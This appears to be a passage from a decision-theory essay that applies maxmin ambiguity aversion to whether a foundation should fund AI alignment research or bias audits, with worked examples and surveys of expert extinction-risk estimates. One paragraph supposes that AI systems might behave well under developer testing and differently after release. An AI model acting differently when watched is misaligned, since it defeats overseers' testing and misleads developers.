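Suppose the director knows that e is 0.04. Research then removes 0.8 percentage points of danger at the highest p, and the audits overtake it only if its spillover exceeds 0.75 points. If she can't rule out a spillover of one point, research loses by 2,500, even though its effect on the main danger is known and fairly large. Doubt about spillover counts against research much as doubt about side effects counts against the vaccine in Courbage and Peter's model.

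A higher p helps offset spillover because it raises the benefit of research and leaves the harm unchanged, whereas a larger L multiplies both equally. A maxmin chooser can therefore favor research more than someone who uses averages. Suppose the director knows that e is 0.04 and that the spillover is 0.5 percentage points. At the midpoint for p, the research removes 0.42 points of risk and adds 0.5, so it makes the world slightly more dangerous, and someone who used averages would not fund it. At the highest p, it removes 0.8 points and adds 0.5, so the maxmin director funds it. By her calculation, it beats the audits by 2,500.

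The formula pairs the lowest effect with the highest spillover, which is sometimes too pessimistic. The methods that do most for safety may also be the ones that make systems most useful to customers, and a method that fails may have no spillover because nobody adopts it. Suppose the research either succeeds, with an effect of 0.08 and a spillover of 0.6 points, or achieves little, with an effect of 0.01 and no spillover. At the highest p, the research saves 10,000 units if it succeeds and 2,000 if it doesn't, so it beats the audits by at least 1,500. Pairing the effect of 0.01 with the spillover of 0.6 points would have made it lose by 4,500. Anyone who uses the formula with separate ranges should check that the lowest effect and the highest spillover could occur together.

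### When the effect depends on how great the danger is

The same question arises about p and e. Gilboa and Schmeidler show how to combine two independent sets of priors. The joint set contains every pairing of a prior from one with a prior from the other, along with all mixtures of those pairings. The mixtures don't affect the scores here, because an option always reaches its lowest expected utility at an unmixed pairing. The condition for a reversal assumes a joint set of this kind, but whatever makes the danger high or low may also determine whether research works.

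Suppose the director thinks only two combinations are possible. Either p is 0.20 and the research cuts it by a tenth, or p is 0.01 and the research raises it by a fiftieth. The ranges for p and e have the same endpoints as in the backfire case, yet research is now the maxmin choice by a wide margin. If we swap the two effects, research is no longer the maxmin choice.

| Combinations of p and e in her set | Research | Audits | Result |
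|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.10) and (0.01, −0.02) | −180,000 | −199,500 | Research wins by 19,500 |
| (0.20, −0.02) and (0.01, 0.10) | −204,000 | −199,500 | Audits win by 4,500 |
| Any p in the range with any e in the range | −204,000 | −199,500 | Audits win by 4,500 |

If p is 0.01, a backfire raises the danger to 0.0102, a loss of 200 units. A maxmin chooser ignores this loss because that world is otherwise very good. She does consider a backfire where p is 0.20, because it makes the worst world in her set even worse.

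We can easily explain either row of the table. For the first row, perhaps p is low in worlds where developers would have made their systems safe anyway, so more research has little left to fix and may mainly bring better products sooner. Where p is high, the research deals with a problem that nobody has solved. For the second row, perhaps p is high because systems behave well when developers test them and differently afterwards. Research that helped systems pass the tests would then falsely reassure developers, who would release dangerous systems earlier. Where p is low, the same methods would do what they appear to do. A director who can't exclude either explanation has both rows in her set, and her scores are those of the second. To change those scores, defenders of the research have to give her grounds for excluding the explanation in which it backfires just where the danger is greatest,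 because she will still have the second row in her set if they only show that a more hopeful explanation is also possible.

Alary and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for the smooth model. Ambiguity aversion raises a person's chosen effort if the last unit of effort is worth more under the less favourable priors, and lowers it if that unit is worth less. Proportional reductions and the pattern in the first row of the table are two ways to meet that requirement.

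Maxmin is more extreme than the smooth model because only the worst part of the set counts. Suppose the research cuts p by a tenth where p is 0.20 but backfires by a fiftieth where p is 0.198, leaving dangers of 0.18 and 0.20196. Research scores −201,960 and loses to the audits by 2,460, despite its large benefit at the highest p. The worst p for doing nothing need not be the worst p for the research, so comparing the options at a single value can mislead. If the research instead backfires at every p up to 0.195 and helps only above that, the greatest danger it can leave is 0.1989, and it beats the audits by 600. The director's beliefs about the last half a percentage point would then lead her to fund a programme that does harm over nearly all of her range. Few people could defend such precise beliefs about AI, so a verdict that depends on them deserves little trust.

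Correlation also affects whether the director should split her money. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* shows that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to split a donation between charities. It gives her no reason to do so in the three original cases, because the combination of the highest p and the lowest e is the worst for the research, for the audits and for any mixture of them. The score of a mixture therefore lies between the scores of the two grants. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition, two options are independent only if some single prior is the worst for both.

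If the research helps when the danger is 0.20 and backfires when it is 0.198, there is no such prior. Suppose the benefits of each grant grow in proportion to the money, and the director puts 8 per cent of her budget into research and the rest into audits. The research grant lowers a danger of 0.20 to 0.1984 and raises a danger of 0.198 to 0.1983. Her score, including 460 units from the audits, is −197,940. That is 1,560 better than spending everything on audits and 4,020 better than spending everything on research. The two options hedge each other, as the bets on red and black did in Ellsberg's urn.

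### When a small grant may achieve nothing

The lowest effect can also depend on the budget. Research may have no effect until enough people are working on a problem, and that number may be unknown. Suppose the threshold is either one grant or two. A director with money for only one grant faces a lowest effect of zero, so she pays for audits. With money for two, she is sure to reach the threshold. If the lowest effect is then 0.01, two research grants save at least 2,000 units at the highest p, while two sets of audits save 1,000, so she should put everything into research. A cautious foundation with a small budget might do the same if another funder agreed to join it.

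Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, studied how people behave when both the danger and the effort needed are uncertain. They had climate change in mind, and they point out that pessimism makes doing nothing look very bad, but makes spending a great deal on prevention and then suffering the same damage look even worse.

The 1,500 participants were a representative sample of the Spanish population. Each belonged to a group of five, and each member had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. Members could pay into a pot, privately and all at the same time, but the payments made the safe more secure only if the pot reached a threshold of either €5 or €10. Some participants knew the exact chances of losing the money, while others knew only a limit on those chances. Some knew that the two thresholds were equally likely, while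 others knew only that the threshold was one or the other.

If the players follow maxmin, and at least some of them like risk, average payments should be highest when both the chances and the threshold are ambiguous, and next highest when only the chances are. This is probably because a pessimist acts as if the pot had to reach €10, and in this game enough money does buy some protection. The payments could turn out to be too small, but they could never make a theft more likely.

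Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no difference in average payments between any of the groups, and the sample was large enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking reacted no differently from the rest, so inattention is probably not the explanation. Exact odds may feel vague to most people anyway. Another possible explanation is that the instructions never drew attention to what the participants did not know, whereas people arguing about AI do so constantly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a foundation would behave after hearing that argument, and it has no bearing on whether the foundation ought to follow maxmin. It does suggest that ambiguity alone can't be relied on to make the public more willing to pay for protection.

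### Checking someone else's argument

A reader who meets an argument from maxmin for some measure against catastrophe can test it in a few steps.

1. Find the lowest effect that the argument allows. If it uses a single figure, such as a best estimate, look for the evidence that rules out zero.
2. Multiply that effect by the highest p and by L, and compare the product with the lowest benefit of the alternative. The alternative should have a range too.
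3. If the lowest effect is zero or negative, set aside everything the argument says about the size of the catastrophe.
4. Ask whether the measure removes a share of the danger or a fixed number of percentage points. If it removes points, the highest p should not appear in the comparison at all.
5. Subtract the largest spillover that one can't exclude, unless the range for the effect already includes it.
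6. Ask which effects go with the highest values of p, including those just below the top, and what reason there is to think so.
7. Check that the scores measure how the world turns out. Greaves and colleagues distinguish this from the difference that a donor makes compared with doing nothing, and a cautious person who scores her own difference can reach another answer from the same numbers.

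## Caution about the world or caution about one's own contribution

So far, the foundation director has judged each grant by the total harm the world may suffer after she makes it. She could instead judge it by the difference it makes compared with leaving the money unspent, and be cautious about that difference. Aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution is called difference-making aversion. Greaves and colleagues argue that people who cite ambiguity as a reason to avoid work on existential risk are implicitly relying on this aversion.

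Someone who holds a ticket on yellow in Ellsberg's urn can take either attitude too. If she cares about her total winnings, she should buy a second ticket on black, because it hedges the first. But if she considers only the new ticket's winnings, then under maxmin she should buy one on red, whose chance is known, because a ticket on black might be worth nothing.

### The same grants, scored by what they add

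A person who uses a single probability assignment gets the same ranking either way, because she subtracts the same amount from every option. With a set of priors, the order of the steps matters. So far the director has scored an option f by its lowest expected utility. If she cares about her contribution, she first subtracts what would happen under each prior if she did nothing, and only then looks for the lowest figure:

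min { E_P[u(f)] − E_P[u(nothing)] : P in C }.

If p is 0.01, research with a known effect of 0.04 saves only 400 units, while audits save 500 whatever p is. Scoring by contribution therefore favors the audits by 100 units, even though the director is certain that the research works and is unsure only about the danger.

| What she knows about e | Research's lead over audits, by total harm | Research's lead over audits, by contribution |
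|---|---|---|
| Known effect: 0.04 | 7,500 | −100 |
| Possible failure: 0 to 0.08 | −500 | −500 |
| Possible backfire: −0.02 to 0.10 | −4,500 | −4,500 |

The two scores disagree only in the first row. Research that might backfire does the most damage where p is highest, which is also where total harm is greatest, so both scores use the same prior. Research that is sure to help contributes least where p is lowest, so the scores use different priors. It wins by contribution only if its lowest effect exceeds 0.05, compared with 0.0025 by total harm. If the lowest effect a director can vouch for is between those figures, her choice depends on whether she is cautious about the world or about her own contribution. Outside that range, both scores lead to the same choice.

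Her attitude also determines which forecasts she should listen to. If she judges by contribution, only the lowest estimate of p affects the score of research with a known effect, so it makes no difference whether p could be as high as 0.20 or 0.50. If p might be as low as 0.001, the score falls from 400 to 40, and if p can't be below 0.0125, research at least ties. Higher stakes also raise the score, and research would win if a catastrophe caused a loss of more than 1,250,000 units. But if she can't rule out that p is zero, no stakes are high enough for research to win.

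The two scores agree again if research removes a fixed number of percentage points, because its contribution is then the same under every prior.

Difference-making aversion removes the contrast between the two doctors, because doubt about the danger now counts against acting, as doubt about the remedy does. Compared with no treatment, treating the patient with the unclear diagnosis changes expected utility by −7.5 if the chance of illness is 5 per cent and by 2.5 if it is 25 per cent. If his doctor is cautious about her own contribution, she sends him home, just as the other doctor withholds the new drug. The patient could reasonably complain, because he wants to be well and doesn't care how much the doctor contributed.

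The two attitudes can also lead people to divide their effort differently. Greaves and colleagues imagine a woman who can improve her country's welfare after an election, in proportion to how well she knows the winning party. She has to get to know a party before the election, when two parties seem equally well placed to win but the odds are ambiguous. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution, she gets to know both parties, so that she will be equally useful whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about how the country fares, she has reason to get to know only the party that would otherwise govern worse.

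### Two cautious people who save fewer lives

Greaves and colleagues define benevolence as a preference for whatever makes the world better, and they ask whether wanting to make a difference is the same thing. In one of their examples, Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six people and fourteen still die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. Someone who only wants his own contribution to be as large as possible would hope for the severe landslide. That hope is ugly but harmless, because Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is. The problem is more serious when people face uncertainty and their caution affects what they do.

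To show this for ambiguity, Greaves and colleagues return to Ellsberg's two urns. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, while a win on the unknown urn does good equivalent to saving, say, 10.5 lives. Both women think the share of black balls in the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent.

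Each woman expects to save 5 lives by betting on the known urn and between 4.2 and 6.3 by betting on the unknown one. If each applies maxmin to her own contribution, both bet on the known urn, because 5 is more than the worst case of 4.2. Exactly one of them then wins, and together they save 10 lives. Both know before they choose that if they both bet on the unknown urn instead, exactly one of them would still win and the result would be worth 10.5 lives.

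The next table gives the lowest expected total for each pair of bets, which is what they would look at if they cared about the total.

| | Rochana bets on the known urn | Rochana bets on the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Bussaba bets on the known urn | 10 | 9.2 |
| Bussaba bets on the unknown urn | 9.2 | 10.5 |

Two women who dislike ambiguity in the total might also end up with 10, if each expected the other to choose the known urn. They could fix this with a phone call, because once either commits to the unknown urn, the other wants to choose it too. A call wouldn't help two women who each score only their own contribution. Bussaba's score doesn't include the lives Rochana saves, so Bussaba chooses the known urn whatever Rochana promises.

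Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat. It occurs when people agree about the probabilities and each makes the best choice given what the others do, yet every stable combination of choices is certain to turn out worse than some other combination open to them. The definition excludes failures caused by mistaken beliefs about other people, a bad habit that everyone expects everyone else to follow, or disagreement about the facts, though these can also defeat benevolent people. With those causes excluded, the failure in the urn case can only be due to people's preferences.

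Suppose the directors of two foundations know that p is 0.20 and that exactly one of two research programmes will work, depending on how developers come to build advanced systems. The programme that works will cut p by 4 per cent, but the directors can't rule out any probability that it will be the first. Each programme's lowest possible contribution is therefore zero. If each director considers only the lowest contribution their own grant could make, both will pay for audits, which save 500 units each, or 1,000 in total. If each funded a different programme, they would save 8,000. Even if one director promised to fund the first programme, the other would still prefer audits, because the second programme might contribute nothing. A director who cared about the total would fund the second programme.

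The argument shows that difference-making aversion expresses benevolence poorly, but not that it is wrong. Greaves and colleagues admit that someone could deny that benevolence conflicts with collective defeat, although they find that position unattractive. Their case against caution about ambiguity is also weaker than their case against caution about risk. A person averse to known risks in her own contribution will sometimes reject an option that gives the world at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. Someone averse only to ambiguity in her contribution can avoid that mistake.

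People could also avoid collective defeat by scoring the contribution of their whole group. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people rather than include everyone, and they suspect that this reasoning leads back to plain benevolence. Under maxmin, it leads only part of the way. A single body that controlled every grant in the world and scored research at 400 and audits at 500 would still choose audits because the danger might be small. No other donor could interfere with its plans, but its choice would still leave people exposed to the larger danger.

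### Whether work against catastrophe makes the future more ambiguous

Donors can learn a good deal from trials and surveys about what a carefully chosen health programme does, whereas the effect of work against man-made extinction risks is often largely guesswork. Greaves and colleagues make an exception for asteroids, where the estimates are much better grounded. The usual argument from ambiguity infers from this difference in evidence that a contribution to extinction risk work is more ambiguous. Greaves and colleagues reply that the amount of danger humanity faces is already extremely ambiguous, and that we have no particular reason to think attempts to reduce it make the total more ambiguous rather than less.

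The running example allows a check. The table gives the range of expected loss after each choice.

| The director's choice | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Audits | 9,500 | 199,500 | 190,000 |
| Research, known effect of 0.04 | 9,600 | 192,000 | 182,400 |
| Research, effect from 0 to 0.08 | 9,200 | 200,000 | 190,800 |
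| Research, effect from −0.02 to 0.10 | 9,000 | 204,000 | 195,000 |

Research with a known effect makes the future less ambiguous, as they suggest it might in their reply, but research that might backfire makes it more ambiguous. Since the highest p is twenty times the lowest, research narrows the range only if its lowest effect is more than a twentieth of its highest. If the effect could be as large as 0.08, for example, it would have to be at least 0.004 to avoid widening the range. Anyone who seriously doubts whether research does any good therefore has a particular reason to expect it to increase ambiguity, so the reply fails for them.

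The width of the range of expected losses is only a rough guide to the maxmin choice. When research might fail, the range widens by 800 units, but only because its lower end falls, and a maxmin chooser considers only the highest expected loss. Whether a measure reliably lowers that loss is a better test than whether it adds ambiguity overall.

Some philosophers who favour work on the far future consider both kinds of ambiguity aversion irrational. If they are right, both scores are irrelevant. Others defend ambiguity aversion. Someone who rejects it still has to choose a value for e, but she can use her best estimate, whereas a maxmin chooser uses the lowest.

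### Buchak's three programmes

In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Greaves and colleagues. She finds that ambiguity aversion favours the safer kind of charity even for a donor who wants the world as a whole to go well. Her model has a bad outcome worth −100, such as nuclear war, a neutral one worth 0, and a very good one worth 100, such as settling other galaxies. The donor can support one of three programmes.

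- A steady increase programme does a small amount of good almost regardless of what happens. Distributing bednets against malaria is Buchak's kind of example.
- Existential insurance lowers the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point. Campaigns against nuclear weapons or for precautions against pandemics belong here.
- An existential lottery ticket raises the chance of the very good outcome by one percentage point, as a programme to colonise Mars might.

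Each programme adds one unit of expected value, so a donor who maximises expected utility is indifferent among them. A donor who gives extra weight to worse outcomes prefers the insurance, then the steady programme, then the lottery ticket. Risk aversion therefore supports work against catastrophe when the odds are known.

Buchak then replaces the one-percentage-point figure with an interval around it. If the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points, it adds between 0.5 and 1.5 units, while the steady programme still adds one. An ambiguity-averse donor now prefers the steady programme. If the lottery ticket has an equally wide interval, she is indifferent between it and the insurance, because under this rule it doesn't matter whether the extra value arrives in a bad world or a good one. For a donor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity, the choice between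 the insurance and the steady programme depends on which dislike is stronger.

The apparent contradiction arises because Buchak's model gives the chance of disaster before anyone acts a single precise value, while Greaves and colleagues have in mind a chance that nobody knows. When the director knows this chance, her contribution and the final total differ by a known amount, so caution about one is the same as caution about the other. Putting both versions into Buchak's model shows how much this difference matters. The figures below are the lowest expected values, excluding the very good outcome, which neither programme changes.

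| Chance of disaster beforehand | What the insurance removes | Steady programme | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 to 1.5 points, unknown | −9 | −9.5 |
| 5 to 15%, unknown | A tenth of the chance, whatever it is | −14 | −13.5 |
| 5 to 15%, unknown | 0.5 to 1.5 points, unknown and unrelated to the chance | −14 | −14.5 |

In all three rows the donor knows only that the insurance will remove between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The insurance is the better choice in the second row, where her uncertainty about that figure comes entirely from the size of the danger and the larger cuts come in the more dangerous worlds. An unknown starting point is not enough to make the insurance better. In the last row she doubts the remedy independently of the danger, and the steady programme is still the better choice, even though she cares only about the total.

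So neither argument settles the case of alignment research. Greaves and colleagues are right that ambiguity about the hazard is no reason for a benevolent person to avoid such research. But the director is also unsure about e. Buchak's result applies to that uncertainty, and scoring total harm instead of contribution does not reduce it.

### A model with both scores

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies both kinds of caution to a more detailed model. Laura Duffy, who built the model, compared charities for people and animals with two hypothetical types of project to reduce existential risk. A "risky" project would reduce risk by a large amount on average, but is less likely to have any effect and could well make matters worse. A "conservative" project would reduce risk by less on average, but is likely to help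 and unlikely to backfire. Duffy also varied how long the benefits would last, from 100 to 1,000 years in one version and from 10,000 to 100,000 years in another.

The table gives scores in powers of ten for each $1,000 spent, so 3 means at least a thousand units of benefit and −3 means harm on a similar scale. The last two columns include strong ambiguity aversion, which gives extra weight to the more pessimistic estimates. The last column also includes a moderate aversion to bad states of the world. Because the units differ between columns, only the signs can be compared across a row.

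| Project | Expected value | Difference made | State of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer benefits | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| Conservative, longer benefits | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both risky projects become worse than doing nothing on either score, and both conservative ones still do at least as well as the malaria charity. This matches the running example, where the two attitudes agree once research might backfire. Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses, so the model is better evidence about how the scores behave than about any real project.

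Rethink Priorities also tried a stricter definition of making a difference. In the results above, a project makes a difference if it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Under the stricter definition, it makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. For a donor moderately averse to achieving nothing or doing harm by this definition, even the conservative project with longer benefits scores below zero. By the same standard, someone who wears a seat belt for forty years and never has a crash has gained nothing from it, which seems a poor way to judge a precaution. The running example uses the milder definition, and research with a known effect still loses.

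### Reasons for minding one's own contribution

Public bodies have to account for the money they spend. An agency that pays for bias audits may be able to point to hiring tools that firms repaired, whereas one that pays for alignment research may have little to show except that no catastrophe has happened yet. This is a good reason to ask for evidence that the research works. But the two scores differ only when the agency already knows that the research works well enough and doesn't know how great the danger is. A city that builds a flood barrier is in the same position, and we don't usually call the barrier a waste just because the river might have stayed low. If the council had not built one and the river flooded, residents would want it to account for that decision too.

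Another defence appeals to the rule that one should do no harm. A director might follow this rule in refusing to fund research that could raise p from 0.20 to 0.204, but she would also refuse on grounds of total harm. Where the scores rank the options differently, research adds at least 400 units under every prior in her set. It therefore does no harm, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer a sure 500 units to a range from 400 to 8,000.

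Comparing options with doing nothing raises another problem, because it is often unclear what doing nothing means. Suppose the foundation already supports the research and will renew the grant unless the director intervenes. Compared with renewal, switching to audits gains 100 units if p is 0.01 and loses 7,500 if p is 0.20, so she keeps the research. If the foundation had supported audits by default, switching to research would lose 100 units at worst, and she would keep the audits. She keeps whatever the foundation already funds, although the facts about the world are the same in both cases. Greaves and colleagues accept a baseline of doing nothing for the sake of argument, and they point out that anyone who doubts it has a further objection to these preferences.

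A private donor can give a more personal reason for preferring safer causes. If she pays for bednets and children survive who would have died, she has done something significant with her life. If she makes the same sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe that was never coming, she may feel it was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this wish for meaning explains why many philanthropists prefer safer causes, and they don't condemn every such wish. They object to a donor who hopes to find meaning in benevolence but follows preferences that conflict with it. The objection doesn't apply to a donor who openly wants something for herself. A legislature can't use her defence, because it isn't spending the money to give its members' lives meaning.

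Even someone who accepts one of these reasons may not choose audits. Greaves and colleagues remark that the long-run effects of measures aimed at the near future are enormously ambiguous, perhaps more so than those of work on existential risk. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* acknowledges that even the evidence on bednets relies partly on best guesses and that such programmes may have indirect effects, but it sets these worries aside. The running example also sets them aside, by fixing the benefit of audits at 500 units and assuming that audits don't change p. Audits could lower p by training regulators who later deal with more dangerous systems, or raise it by using up the political attention that stricter rules would need. If they might raise p by a hundredth of a percentage point, their lowest contribution drops to 400, the same as that of research whose effect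 is known. If they might raise it by a twentieth of a point, it drops to zero. A director who is cautious about her contribution can't count such possibilities against research while ignoring them for audits. If she counts them for everything, she may find that no grant beats leaving the money in the bank.

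## Setting the range for the probability of catastrophe

The range for p in the running example, 0.01 to 0.20, is only an illustration. A foundation making a real grant has to build its range from the published estimates of researchers and forecasters, which run from 0 to 1. Part of that spread comes from differences in the questions people answered rather than from ambiguity.

### The published estimates

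AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published it in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

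Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers from 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

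The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked a panel how likely this is. The panel's AI experts answered once for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Other groups are also worth asking. Kauk notes that in a forecasting tournament whose results the Institute published in 2023, the estimates of domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record) differed by roughly a factor of ten.

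| Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
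| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

A value of p is only useful together with an L for the same event. If the director took 0.62 from the last row and kept L at a million units, research with a known effect of 0.04 would seem better than audits by 24,300 units, whereas its advantage at 0.10 is 3,500. This mistake is easy to make because "catastrophe" can refer to different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The 272 experts in that study thought that 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Someone could agree with them and still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent.

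The hazard is also the probability of catastrophe if no one does anything more, whereas survey respondents allow for what they expect governments and companies to do. For example, some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Estimates that include such responses are the right baseline for a single grant, because the director wants to know the danger that remains after everyone else has acted. A large government needs a different baseline, because these estimates already include its own expected response.

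Some estimates are explicitly conditional. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If the director gives that assumption a 50 per cent chance of holding, and puts the risk at 10 per cent otherwise, his overall estimate is 40 per cent.

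### Disagreement and ambiguity

Suppose ten forecasters each give p a precise value, and their values range from 1 to 20 per cent. They disagree, but none of them finds the danger ambiguous. Ten others all say 10 per cent, but each finds the danger ambiguous and adds that anything from 1 to 20 per cent would be reasonable. A survey that collects one number per person would show a wide spread for the first group and none for the second.

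Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and helped develop the methods behind current AI, seems to belong to the second group. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that 10 per cent seems "not an unreasonable estimate". Others give only a lower limit, although a maxmin chooser also needs the upper one. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the chance is at least 10 per cent, which he calls absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

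Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, although differences in definition and wording may account for some of it. Stated probabilities of extinction are unlikely to be much more reliable than these dates.

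*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) comes closer to separating experts' own uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Across all its questions, each made up roughly half of the variation. But many of the questions were about quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI. A forecaster can be unsure of such a quantity and still have definite odds in mind, so the result doesn't measure ambiguity about p.

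It would be better to ask people for a probability and then for a range around it. Kauk did this with 241 large language models. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but the tops of the ranges were on average 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. The models' agreement is not a good reason for a director to narrow her own range. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, so 241 similar answers may be little more evidence than one.

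If a director has no estimate of her own and can't tell whose judgement is better, disagreement among other people makes the probability of catastrophe ambiguous for her. Ellsberg counted conflict between sources as a cause of ambiguity for this reason. But the director can leave even a sincerely held estimate out of her range if she finds that it rests on a mistake or answers a different question.

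### Dangers that nobody has described

In Ellsberg's first urn problem, every ball is red or black and only the proportion is unknown. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that with advanced AI nobody can even list all the possible outcomes. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who works only from past events will miss the last two groups.

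They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given details as specific as the street corner and the wind speed.

The survey questions on extinction partly avoid this difficulty because they define the catastrophe by its result. A respondent can therefore allow for routes to extinction that she hasn't thought of, whereas adding up only the routes she can name would tend to give too low a figure. But her allowance for unknown routes is a guess with no obvious upper limit.

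Unimagined possibilities can lower p as well as raise it, because they include new safeguards. They also include ways for a safety programme to go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues expect their procedure to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give an implausible story a low weight once someone has written it out. A foundation that pays people to write such scenarios about the danger could also have them write some about the research it plans to fund.

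### How one estimate can decide the grant

Suppose 99 advisers tell the director that p is 0.01 and one tells her that it is 0.70. Without the last adviser, research with a known effect of 0.04 saves 400 units, 100 fewer than the audits. If she can't exclude his figure, maxmin has her compare the options at 0.70, where research saves 27,500 more than the audits. The average of all hundred estimates is about 0.017, at which research would save only 176 more. Another thousand advisers who said 0.01 would lower the average enough to favor the audits, but they would not change the maxmin choice.

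The top of a range built in this way can only rise as more people answer. Kauk reports that answers to the 2023 survey went as high as 100 per cent, so a director who excluded nobody would have to set the highest p at 1. The top also depends on who answers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that the series over-represents safety teams. Irving may be right, but his interview doesn't show how many informed people would say the same.

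She could ignore the extremes, but then the result depends heavily on where she sets the cutoff. The next table shows, for four possible values of the highest p, the lowest effect at which research matches the audits.

| Highest p | Where the figure comes from | Effect needed to tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Expert panel's median if progress is slow | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | The same panel's median if progress is rapid | 0.005 |
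| 0.20 | Running example | 0.0025 |
| 0.70 | Top of the middle 90 per cent of researchers in 2023 | 0.0007 |

The running example is not especially alarmist, since 26 per cent of the researchers in the latest survey gave a probability of at least 25 per cent, so even the middle half of their answers extends beyond 0.20. The fiercely debated choice between 0.10 and 0.70 changes the grant only if the lowest effect lies between 0.0007 and 0.005. If the lowest effect is zero or negative, research loses in every row. The director should choose a cut-off before she knows which grant it favours, then check whether a different cut-off would change her decision.

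### The same standard for dangers and effects

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the high values of p rest on arguments and the judgement of informed people rather than on data. If that is enough to put 0.70 in the set of probabilities, it should also be enough to put low or negative values in the set of intervention effects. By the same rule, a sceptic who dismisses extinction as speculation shouldn't object to safety research on the grounds of a speculative backfire.

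To illustrate the rule, suppose a strict standard allows only a middling estimate, and a lenient one also allows minority views backed by a serious argument. The middling and minority estimates are 0.10 and 0.70 for p, from the surveys, and 0.04 and −0.02 for e, from the running example.

| Standard for p | Standard for e | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: 0.10 | Strict: 0.04 | Research wins by 3,500 |
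| Lenient: 0.70 | Strict: 0.04 | Research wins by 27,500 |
| Strict: 0.10 | Lenient: −0.02 | Audits win by 2,500 |
| Lenient: 0.70 | Lenient: −0.02 | Audits win by 14,500 |

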